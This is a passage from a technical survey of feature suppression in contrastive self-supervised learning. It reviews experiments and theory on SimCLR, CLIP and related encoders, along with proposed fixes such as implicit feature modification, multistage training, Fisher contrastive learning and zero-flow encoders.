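If the arrow encoder relies on hue, its developer could make the task harder by comparing each picture only with others of the same hue. Hue would then not help in finding the partner, so the encoder would have to use the direction.

The drawback, shown in Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues, is that every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses a set of features $S$ if the two views and all the negatives share the same values of $S$. The loss must then be as low as possible separately for each value of $S$, so the outputs must cover the sphere evenly for each value. The outputs therefore have the same distribution for every value, which is the definition of suppression. The arrow encoder would then encode the arrow's direction but no longer its hue. This result requires the assumptions of Proposition 1 and negatives that match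 exactly in $S$. Hard negatives in practice match only partly, so a trade-off is more likely than complete suppression.

Robinson and colleagues looked for this trade-off in Trifeature, a set of 100,000 synthetic images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained SimCLR without its usual colour distortion, which left colour available as a shortcut. They then made the task harder in two ways, by lowering the temperature, which gives similar pairs more weight, and by sampling negatives that resemble the input. With easy settings, a linear probe could read colour well but shape and texture badly, and with hard settings the pattern reversed. In a second dataset, of handwritten digits pasted over photographs of objects, training with the easiest settings made the object class harder to read than it was before. They proposed a method called implicit feature modification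 to try to avoid the trade-off.

The same encoders show that a lower loss can accompany worse features. Among 33 encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors in reading colour but more in reading shape and texture. Among 7 encoders trained on the pasted digits, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on the digits but more on the objects. A developer who chose the Trifeature encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to get one that was worse at shape.

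However, the encoders were trained at different temperatures and with different negatives, and Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the losses comparable. Most of the variation therefore comes from the training settings. The correlation does not show that shape gets worse as a single training run lowers its loss, and seven encoders is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

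### Three tests with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets in which they could control how strongly two features compete. In the first, they laid copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph at nine fixed places, before cropping the image and distorting its colours. As they increased the number of different digit images, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size made almost no difference. A supervised network lost hardly any accuracy on the objects, but it was trained on the object labels, so the digits were useless to it.

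The second dataset places two digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels, with no artefact. One digit always measures 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranges from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. Chen, Luo and Li tested how well a linear probe could classify a 20 by 20 digit shown alone. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Width of the other digit in pretraining | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
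|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit falls from 98.7 to about 20 per cent, close to that of a network with random weights, while its accuracy on the larger digit stays above 98 per cent. The fall happens because one object dominates the other. Random crops often cut out the small digit, but they can't fully explain the fall, because that digit is the same size in every column. Crowding doesn't explain it either, since SimCLR still scored above 96 per cent when Chen, Luo and Li placed up to 16 digits of equal size on the canvas. A lower temperature delays the fall but doesn't prevent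 it, in line with the Trifeature results.

The third dataset adds extra channels to each image alongside red, green and blue. Each channel is all zeros or all ones, and together they encode a random number in binary. The augmentations don't change these channels, so both views carry the same number. Adding a few such bits sharply lowered the accuracy of linear probes on handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture entirely. Other contrastive losses also failed, as did BYOL, a method without negatives, in a preliminary test. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected much less.

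So few bits are enough because the number of possible values doubles with each bit. Fifteen bits can take 32,768 values, so in a batch of 1,024 images about 97 per cent have a value that no other image shares, and the bits alone identify the partner. A batch would need more than a billion images to make 30 bits ambiguous. Chen, Luo and Li found the same exponential relation between bits and batch size when they trained networks on the spread term alone, using images that contained only random bits. That experiment did not show that a huge batch would stop a full contrastive model from ignoring content, and on CIFAR-10 no batch size they tried did so.

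Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic. The random bits are an extreme case, because they differ between almost all images and survive every augmentation. A mark that only distinguishes two hospitals can reduce the loss by at most one bit, which leaves plenty for other features to reduce. The growing digit is closer to ordinary photographs, where a large object often appears beside a small one.

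These tests all use linear probes, so they measure how easy a feature is to read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, turn this into a definition. They choose the features of interest in advance as functions $h_1, \ldots, h_q$ of the input, each with an average of zero, and compute the error of the best linear readout:

$$e_j(f) = \inf_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_j(x) - a^\top (f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x))\right)^2\right]$$

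The encoder suppresses features in their sense if any $e_j$ is above zero, which is a much weaker condition than that of Robinson and colleagues. For example, the arrow encoder that records the exact hue distinguishes hues perfectly. But if the target is $\cos 2\alpha$, which separates red and cyan from the two hues midway between them, no linear readout of that encoder does better than guessing the average. SimCLR's 20 per cent on the small digit therefore shows that a linear classifier can no longer read the digit, but not whether other methods could recover it.

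### Which features win

Proposition 1 does not determine which optimal encoder training will find. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, answer this for a linear encoder and a simplified contrastive loss. In their model, an image is the sum of a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature (grass or forest background), and noise. Among all encoders that minimise the loss, they study the one with the smallest weights, a standard way to make "simplest" precise.

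Their first theorem covers encoders whose output has too few dimensions to represent all the features. Some of these encoders minimise the loss and still record the class, but the loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the dataset, as many as its output can hold. If backgrounds vary more than the features that distinguish dogs from cats, it drops the distinguishing features. In a simulation that trained a linear encoder by gradient descent, the class feature also faded once an irrelevant feature had the larger variance.

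This suggests using a larger output, and Xue and colleagues tested the idea by adding one random bit to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose from 11.7 to 38.5 per cent as they widened the network and its output 32-fold. Some of this gain may have come from the wider network being more powerful, rather than from reduced suppression. Under their second theorem, a larger output does not help when almost every image has its own irrelevant feature and the augmentations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact. Random bits fit this description, and with 15 bits on handwritten digits, a larger output did not solve the problem.

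The theorems depend on training ending at the solution with the smallest weights, and researchers have not settled whether gradient descent generally reaches it. In related work, *Whence the Voice?* (2026) analyses a method that learns to locate sounds in video without labels. It shows that when a scene has two sound sources, the one whose sound and image initially match better can dominate the learning signal, partly because a thresholding step in the method amplifies any early advantage.

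Supervised training also favours easy features, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to the contrastive loss alone. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use a standard approximation for very wide networks that splits the training labels into patterns. The error on pattern $i$ shrinks with training time $t$ as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ depends on the network and the data. If a shortcut's $\lambda$ is ten times that of the intended feature, 63 per cent of the error on the intended feature remains when the error on the shortcut has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial value. For linear networks, they prove that features shared by large groups of training examples have a large $\lambda$ and keep more influence after training has finished. Their experiments with a ResNet-18 gave similar results.

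More data can sometimes change which feature a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats supervised learning as compression, in which a complex rule takes longer to describe but may predict the labels better. With little data, the simple shortcut gives the shorter total description, which includes both the rule and the corrections for its errors. With more data, the shortcut's errors add up until the complex rule gives the shorter total. This qualifies the claim that more data of the same kind will not help, but only for shortcuts that make errors. A random number that identifies every image correctly makes none, so adding data does not favour a more complex rule.

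Simplicity bias may be less absolute than it looks, even in well-known cases. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and found that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task with a spectral analysis, which ranks the components of what a network has learned, and finds that networks generally do learn from the photographs too. Predictions that don't depend on a feature are therefore weak evidence that the network never learned it.

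### From synthetic data to CLIP

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of competing features to image-text matching. They gave each image a number, printed it across the top of the image and added it to the end of the captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on this data and tested how well it matched images and captions without numbers. Their score is the sum of six retrieval rates and has a maximum of 600.

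On MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP scored 447.5 after normal fine-tuning but 149.4 after fine-tuning with matching numbers added to each image and its caption, which is lower than before any fine-tuning. On Flickr30k, a second collection, the drop was smaller, from 543.5 to 436.2. VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch, fell from 363.8 to 0.7 on MS-COCO. CLIP's score did not fall when the numbers appeared only in the images or only in the captions, so they harmed it only when they helped match the pairs. This is the strongest evidence so far that the effect extends beyond small models, although the numbers are artificial and were added during fine-tuning, after CLIP's original training.

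Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that InfoNCE can never keep all the details that appear in only some of an image's captions. The theorem assumes that training discards whatever the current caption leaves out. No term in InfoNCE forces this, so the experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

Models without planted artefacts show a milder version of the same pattern. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's image encoder favours larger objects and its text encoder favours the object mentioned first in a caption. The image encoder's bias resembles the result with the growing digit. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows photographs in which a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates and CLIP barely locates the person. Neither finding isolates the loss as the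 cause. *CLIP Under the Microscope* traces the biases to CLIP's training process, partly by analysing LAION captions, and people who write captions also tend to mention the most prominent object first.

CLIP's representations retain some information about the smaller objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear probes to read the attributes of individual objects in computer-generated scenes. The probes' accuracy on image representations fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 per cent with many, still well above chance. SimCLR's near-total loss of the small digit is thus a poor guide to how severe suppression is in CLIP. None of these studies measures how often a deployed model lacks a feature its users need.

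## Contrastive objectives changed to keep more features

An encoder can reach the minimum of InfoNCE while suppressing a feature, so several groups have changed the loss. The smallest change shifts the similarity scores inside InfoNCE, and the largest replaces InfoNCE. All these methods train without task labels.

### Shifting the similarities

In Trifeature, harder negatives made shape easier to read from the representation but made colour more difficult to read. Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. The method moves the representation of the input's partner, $v^+$, and that of each negative, $v_i^-$, by at most $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss most. This weakens the features that the encoder currently uses to identify the partner.

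Differentiating the loss $\ell$ gives the direction:

$$\nabla_{v^+}\ell = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,v, \qquad \nabla_{v_i^-}\ell = \frac{p_i}{\tau}\,v$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to negative $i$. The gradients always point along $-v$ and $v$, wherever the other representations lie. The most damaging moves are therefore $v^+ \to v^+ - \varepsilon v$ and $v_i^- \to v_i^- + \varepsilon v$. Because $v$ has length one, they lower the partner's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raise each negative's by $\varepsilon$:

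$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Suppose a partner has similarity 0.9, a single negative has similarity 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it rises to 0.13, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ both similarities become 0.7 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a random guess between the two. The encoder can lower the loss again by using further features to separate the partner from the negative. Robinson and colleagues train on the average of the ordinary and the shifted loss, so the features already in use still help to reduce it.

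To see how a shift changes image content, they looked up the training image closest to each shifted representation. For a photograph of a car, a shift of 0.1 led to a different car of similar pose and colour, and a shift of 1 changed the pose, colour and type of vehicle.

The change to the loss is nevertheless small. The shifted loss $\ell_\varepsilon$ is ordinary InfoNCE with each negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 times at 0.05. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the two losses differ only by the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$, so an encoder that minimises InfoNCE while suppressing a feature also minimises the shifted loss. Any benefit must come from finite batches or from the path training takes.

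On Trifeature, linear probes classified colour, shape and texture more accurately with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ than with plain SimCLR at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 81.1 per cent. They also trained encoders on lung scans from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A linear model on the frozen representations explained 61.5 per cent of the variation in a measure of how fast patients can breathe out, up from 56.6 per cent. But accuracy in grading symptoms hardly changed, rising from 50.4 to at most 50.6 per cent for breathlessness. The lung-function gain shows that the representation became more useful, but because the scans had no planted artefact, it does not show that the encoder avoided a shortcut.

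In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested implicit feature modification on a harder case, adding a fourth channel containing a handwritten digit to each small CIFAR-10 photograph. A linear probe on SimCLR's representation recognised the photographed object 29 per cent of the time. With implicit feature modification, accuracy fell to 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. But in their Trifeature experiment, the method raised accuracy on shape from 81 to 99 per cent. It seems to help when the encoder has partly learned a feature, and to do little when one feature dominates completely.

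### Learning the remaining features in stages

If all the negatives share a feature with the input, the encoder learns to suppress that feature. Zhang and colleagues make use of this in multistage contrastive learning. They train a first encoder in the normal way and sort its representations into $K$ clusters of similar images. If the first encoder relies on colour, images in the same cluster tend to have similar colours. A second encoder then trains only against negatives from the input's own cluster, where colour is little help. For a third encoder, the negatives must share the input's cluster at both earlier stages. In general,

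$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\mathbb{E}\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_j(x) = c_j(x_i^-)]\, e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where $c_j(x)$ lists the clusters of $x$ at all stages before $j$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two lists match and 0 otherwise. After the last stage, Zhang and colleagues join the outputs of all the encoders into one long representation. The second encoder is free to lose colour because the first one has recorded it.

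Each round of clustering shrinks the groups quickly. Three rounds with five clusters each produce up to 125 groups, or about 800 of Trifeature's 100,000 images per group, and each group must still be large enough to fill a training batch.

With three stages and five clusters, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 objects rose from 29 to 87 per cent, while accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99 per cent. Accuracy on shape in Trifeature rose from 81 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on three attributes of celebrity faces rose by at most 4 percentage points. Multistage training used three encoders and a total of 600 epochs (passes through the data), while SimCLR used one encoder and 200 epochs, so the extra training may account for some of the difference.

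The larger number of encoders probably does not account for most of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used only two clusters per stage, successive encoders failed to capture the photographs until stage 5, when the encoder abruptly captured them better than the digits. Adding encoders did not help until the negatives had become similar enough. Zhang and colleagues noticed the switch because they had labels for both features, but a developer who doesn't know what is missing would not know how many stages to run.

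Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a large version of CLIP. They kept its text encoder fixed and fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image encoder on 12 million captioned images, in three further stages. They tested the result on MMVP, a set of image pairs that CLIP represents almost identically although they visibly differ, such as a rabbit facing left in one image and right in the other. Average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 32.6 per cent.

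The scores move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies 15 items for each of the nine attributes and an overall improvement from 27 to 44 correct out of 135. The score for colour and appearance rose from 40.0 to 80.0 per cent, but the score for orientation and direction fell from 26.7 to 6.7, even though the final representation still contained the original CLIP representation. A feature can therefore remain in a joined representation but lose influence, because the similarity score adds contributions from every stage. The comparison was with OpenAI's original CLIP, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same 12 million images might have produced part of the gain.

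### Adding a reconstruction term

An encoder can't reconstruct its input from a representation that records only a shortcut. For image-text models, Bleeker and colleagues tested a loss that adds this requirement on the caption side. Under latent target decoding, a small decoder takes the caption's representation and predicts the representation that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained text encoder, gives to the same caption. The simpler version of the loss is

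$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ measures the error of the prediction. A second version sets a target $\eta$ for this error and replaces $\beta$ with a weight that rises during training for as long as the error exceeds $\eta$.

Bleeker and colleagues compared this method with implicit feature modification in their test with matching numbers. The table gives scores out of 600, with arrows from plain InfoNCE to the modified loss. The starting points differ slightly between the two methods because their baselines come from separate runs. The first column comes from the reconstruction runs.

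| Model and dataset | InfoNCE, no numbers in training | Numbers, implicit feature modification | Numbers, caption reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.7 → 495.2 | 436.2 → 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 159.4 → 235.5 | 149.4 → 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 71.3 |

Implicit feature modification and reconstruction both help CLIP, which already had useful features before the numbers were added. For VSE++, which starts from scratch, implicit feature modification has no effect, while reconstruction recovers a good part of the drop in score on one dataset and much less on the other. Except perhaps for CLIP on Flickr30k, no model trained with either method comes close to the score it gets without the numbers.

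One reason may be that the added term acts only on the caption encoder. It forces that encoder to keep the words of the caption, but the image encoder can still lower InfoNCE by using the number. The method also relies on Sentence-BERT to determine which parts of a caption matter, and it does not protect anything in the image that the caption leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues consider an extra reconstruction loss impractical for models of CLIP's size because of the computation it requires. That objection applies more to regenerating a caption word by word than to predicting a single vector, which is how Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP. But their datasets contain only 31,000 and 123,287 images, so the computation needed for a full pretraining run remains untested.

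### Fisher contrastive learning

Wu and colleagues drop InfoNCE and borrow a criterion from Fisher's discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. They treat the two views of each image as a group of their own. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how far the two views of an image lie from their midpoint, and $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the midpoints of different images lie from one another. The loss is

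$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\right]$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If both matrices are diagonal, the trace is $\sum_j b_j/(w_j+\lambda)$, in which $b_j$ is the variation of output $j$ between images and $w_j$ its variation between views.

A small example shows why this favours several features. With $\lambda = 0.01$, one output with $b = 1$ and $w = 0.1$ gives a score of 9.1. Adding a second output that copies the first raises the score to 9.5, while adding one that records an independent feature, with the same $b$ and $w$, raises it to 18.2. Unlike InfoNCE, this score keeps growing with each new feature even when one feature already identifies the partner.

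However, a watermark that no augmentation changes has $w = 0$, and with $b = 1$ it scores 100 by itself. The loss ranks features by how well they survive the augmentations, so an encoder with few outputs may still fill them with artefacts.

The same ranking appears in the guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove. For any feature, let $\mu$ be the share of its variance that comes from differences between images, as opposed to random augmentation. Suppose that $d$ independent features have shares of at least $\mu_d$, and that everything unrelated to them has a share of at most $\nu < \mu_d$. Consider an encoder with $d$ outputs, scaled so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. The error of the best linear readout, for any combination of the $d$ features of limited size, is then at most

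$$\frac{a + \eta}{m_\lambda\,(\mu_d - \nu)}, \qquad m_\lambda = \frac{2(1+\lambda)}{(1+2\lambda)^2}$$

Here $a$ is the gap between the architecture's best score and the ideal score, and $\eta$ is the additional gap from imperfect training. If both are zero, a linear probe can read all $d$ features exactly. The theorem therefore applies to the $d$ most stable features, which include the user's content only if the augmentations disturb it less than most other things. A fixed watermark has $\mu = 1$ and ranks first. Under the same conditions, VICReg, a non-contrastive method, selects the same features.

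The experiments are small. In a simulation, two classes formed interlocking curves in 2 of 18 coordinates, and the other 16 contained noise. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3 per cent accuracy on the Fisher representation and 58.0 per cent on SimCLR's.

For the medical test, Wu and colleagues started with encoders that had ImageNet weights and pretrained them on a public collection of 10,298 images of white blood cells. They then fine-tuned them on 82 patients to distinguish acute promyelocytic leukaemia, which can cause fatal bleeding within days if untreated, from other acute myeloid leukaemias. On 24 new patients, the Fisher encoder was right for 18, VICReg for 17 and SimCLR for 16. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 18 out of 24 is about 53 to 90 per cent, so the ranking could easily be chance. Nobody planted or identified a shortcut in the blood images,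 so it is unclear whether feature suppression explains any of the difference.

### Zero-flow encoders

In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute shortcuts to how contrastive methods maximise mutual information, and they propose aiming for a sufficient encoding instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two views of an image. The encoding $f(Y)$ is sufficient if $p(X \mid Y) = p(X \mid f(Y))$, which means that once $f(Y)$ is known, the rest of $Y$ gives no further information about $X$. If both views show a dog and a watermark, an encoder that records only the watermark fails this condition, because the dog in one view also helps to predict the other.

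Their test for sufficiency comes from rectified flow, an image-generation technique that learns velocities that carry samples from one distribution to another along straight lines. If $X$ is drawn from the first distribution and $X'$ independently from the second, the velocity at a point $z$ and time $t$ is the average of $X' - X$ over all pairs whose line passes through $z$ at that time.

If the two distributions are identical, the velocity at the halfway time is zero everywhere. For example, drawing 1 and then 3 is as likely as drawing 3 and then 1. Both pairs have the midpoint 2, so their displacements of 2 and −2 cancel. Wang and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition, that if the halfway velocity is zero everywhere, the distributions are identical.

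To apply this to an encoder, they compare $p(X \mid Y)$ with $p(X \mid f(Y))$. A second network $u$ estimates the velocity, and the two networks train together on

$$\int \omega(t)\,\mathbb{E}\|u_t(X_t, f(Y), Y)\|^2\,dt + \int \mathbb{E}\|X' - X - u_t(X_t, f(Y'), Y)\|^2\,dt$$

where $X_t$ is the point on the line at time $t$ and $(X', Y')$ are views of another image. The second term teaches $u$ the correct velocities. The weight $\omega(t)$ peaks at the halfway time, so the first term pushes the encoder towards encodings for which the halfway velocity vanishes. The encoder must have far fewer outputs than the image has pixels, since copying $Y$ would otherwise satisfy the condition trivially.

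Wang and colleagues then covered the top left ninth of each image with a different random patch and compared linear-probe accuracy with and without the patch. The table gives the results in per cent for STL-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000.

| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, patch | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
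| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The patch reduced SimCLR's accuracy to chance but barely affected the zero-flow encoder. On clean STL-10 images, however, SimCLR was 20 points better, so a developer whose data had no such artefact would lose a lot of accuracy by choosing the zero-flow encoder. The masked autoencoder, an existing reconstruction method, also resisted the patch and was slightly more accurate than the zero-flow encoder. That comparison is loose because the masked autoencoder used a different architecture and training schedule, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the new criterion to plain reconstruction.

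SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder both had only three convolutional layers and were trained for only 5,000 steps, which helps explain the very low accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loss checks the velocity only at sampled points, a shortcut they introduced and the theorem does not cover. The velocity network adds computation, and the method doesn't apply directly to discrete data such as captions.

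### Features kept and features used

None of the five methods needs a list of shortcuts, but they do need settings, such as $\varepsilon$, the number of stages or $\lambda$. Bleeker and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on validation data, which can favour a setting that keeps an unnoticed artefact if the validation and training data both contain it. Choosing the views also depends on knowledge of what matters. Fisher contrastive learning and zero-flow encoders both treat whatever two views share as worth keeping, which can include a hospital's marking on an X-ray, because the marking usually survives cropping and contrast changes as well as the lungs do.

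There is little evidence at foundation-model scale. Multistage training comes closest, since it was used to fine-tune CLIP, but none of these experiments pretrained a large model from scratch with a modified loss. Evidence from audio suggests that developers may not need to modify the loss. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) examines models that match sounds with text and finds that the way a real training corpus is ordinarily built determines which attributes they suppress. Adding recordings whose captions described the suppressed attribute did not restore it, but restructuring the corpus did, with the algorithm unchanged.

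A larger question is whether an encoder that keeps more features leads to classifiers that rely on the right ones. In the horse photographs, a tag appears on 95 per cent of the horse pictures and 5 per cent of the rest. Suppose an improved encoder records both the tag and the animal's shape, shape alone gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the two cues err independently. The most accurate classifier on this data follows the tag whenever the cues disagree, so it scores 95 per cent, the same as if the encoder had suppressed shape. On untagged pictures it still scores 50 per cent, although shape would have given 90.

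Most of the tests above cannot detect this problem. They measure whether the representation retains content. In Trifeature, the CIFAR-10 photographs with digits and the images with random patches, the competing feature is independent of the label, so it doesn't help a downstream classifier predict the label. But in the COVID-19 experiment, the source of a scan almost determined its label, so a classifier could have relied on the annotations however well the encoder represented the lungs.

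Researchers who looked for unwanted features found them. Wang and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images from the representations, and the patch reappeared with both their own encoder and SimCLR. Robinson and colleagues looked for pixel patterns that people cannot see. They altered photographs slightly until a classifier gave a randomly chosen label, then trained a new linear classifier on the altered photographs with those labels. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 56.7 per cent with SimCLR and 55.5 per cent with implicit feature modification, so implicit feature modification had added features to the encoder without removing these patterns.

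Keeping the content is still useful because a developer can repair the classifier by retraining it on untagged photographs, but only after someone notices the tag.

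## Predicting representations instead of reconstructing inputs

When Wang and colleagues pasted random patches onto photographs, SimCLR's performance fell to chance while the masked autoencoder's hardly changed. That result favours reconstruction, but many researchers think that restoring pixels is the wrong goal and that the network should predict representations instead. LeCun introduced this design in 2022 as the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In I-JEPA, the version for images, an encoder receives one region of a photograph, and a second network predicts the representations of blocks outside that region. The target representations come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the encoder's past weights.

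The argument against reconstruction is that squared pixel error, summed over the whole image, weights each feature by how much pixel variation it explains. If a dog sits on a large lawn, the network can lower its loss much more by getting the texture of the grass right than by getting the dog's ears right. In a joint-embedding method, the target is itself a representation, and the encoder can leave the grass out of it.

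Training even favors an encoder that leaves out whatever can't be predicted. Huang (2026) points out in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that when several targets fit the same context, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. If the hidden part of the photograph might show the dog's tail up or down, the prediction falls in between and some loss remains. The encoder can remove that loss by no longer recording the tail, which is harmless unless a later task depends on the tail.

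### A linear model of both families

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when this argument holds. They studied linear networks, for which both problems have exact solutions. The reconstruction model has an encoder matrix $E$ and a decoder matrix $D$, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\|x_i - DE\,\tau(x_i)\|^2$$

where $\tau$ is a random augmentation. The joint-embedding model has only an encoder $W$, and minimises the distance between two views:

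$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\,\|W\tau_1(x_i) - W\tau_2(x_i)\|^2$$

A constraint prevents collapse by keeping the outputs uncorrelated and fixing their average square at one. It closely resembles the penalty in VICReg and stands in for the mechanisms other joint-embedding methods use to prevent collapse.

Each input is the sum of content $x_i$ and nuisance $\gamma_i$, which lie in separate directions. The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content directions, so any nuisance direction it records takes the place of some content. Augmentation turns the input $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i$ into

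$$\tau(\tilde{x}_i) = \tilde{x}_i + \theta + \alpha\gamma$$

where $\theta$ is ordinary augmentation noise and $\gamma$ is a fresh random draw from the same distribution as the nuisance. The number $\alpha$ is the alignment between the augmentations and the nuisance. Suppose, for example, that some X-ray scanners produce brighter images than others. At an alignment of 0 the augmentations leave brightness alone, and at 0.5 they shift it at random by half as much as it typically varies between scans.

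The exact solutions amount to giving every direction a score and keeping those with the highest scores. If a direction has variance $s$ across the images and augmentation adds variance $a$, the scores are equivalent to

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{s}{s+a}, \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } s \cdot \frac{s}{s+a}$$

Joint embedding ranks a direction by the share of its variance that comes from real differences between images. Reconstruction ranks it by that share multiplied by the direction's variance, which formalizes the complaint about grass and ears.

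In supervised learning, by contrast, a linear model gives weight to a nuisance direction only if that direction correlates with the labels in the training set. When nuisance and labels are independent, any such correlation is due to chance and disappears as the sample grows. Van Assel and colleagues proved that the supervised model's weight on the nuisance therefore goes to zero, whatever the augmentations. In both unsupervised families, however, more images only make the estimate of the nuisance variance more precise, so a nuisance that scores above the content still does so with unlimited data.

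The supervised result requires the nuisance to be independent of the labels. The COVID-19 scans used by Kauffmann and colleagues would not have met this condition, even with many more scans from the same two sources.

### How much alignment each family needs

With unlimited data, each family learns the same encoder as it would from content alone if and only if $\alpha^2$ exceeds its threshold:

$$\alpha^2_{\text{JE}} = \max_i\left[\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{t_i}{v_i}\right], \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{RC}} = \max_i\left[\frac{v_i}{\eta^2} - \frac{t_i}{v_i} - 1\right]$$

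JE stands for joint embedding and RC for reconstruction. $v_i$ is the variance of nuisance direction $i$, and $t_i$ is the variance that ordinary augmentation adds to it. Among content directions, the lowest joint-embedding score is $\delta$ and the lowest reconstruction score is $\eta^2$. A negative threshold means no alignment is necessary.

Suppose the content has variance 1, and ordinary augmentation adds variance 0.25 to the content and none to the nuisance. Then the content scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 under both joint embedding and reconstruction. Under joint embedding, a nuisance of variance $v$ scores $v/(v + \alpha^2 v) = 1/(1+\alpha^2)$. The variance cancels, so the score drops below 0.8 once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, regardless of $v$. Under reconstruction, the nuisance scores $v/(1+\alpha^2)$, so a stronger nuisance takes more alignment (a larger $\alpha$) to push below 0.8.

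| Nuisance variance | Alignment needed by joint embedding | Alignment needed by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | none |
| 1 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 4 | above 0.5 | above 2 |
| 16 | above 0.5 | above 4.4 |

The family that needs less alignment changes at the point where the nuisance is as strong as the content. In general, this crossover is at a nuisance variance of $\eta^2/\delta$. Reconstruction needs less alignment than joint embedding if every nuisance is weaker than that, and more if every nuisance is stronger. When some are weaker and others stronger, the result doesn't determine in general which family needs less.

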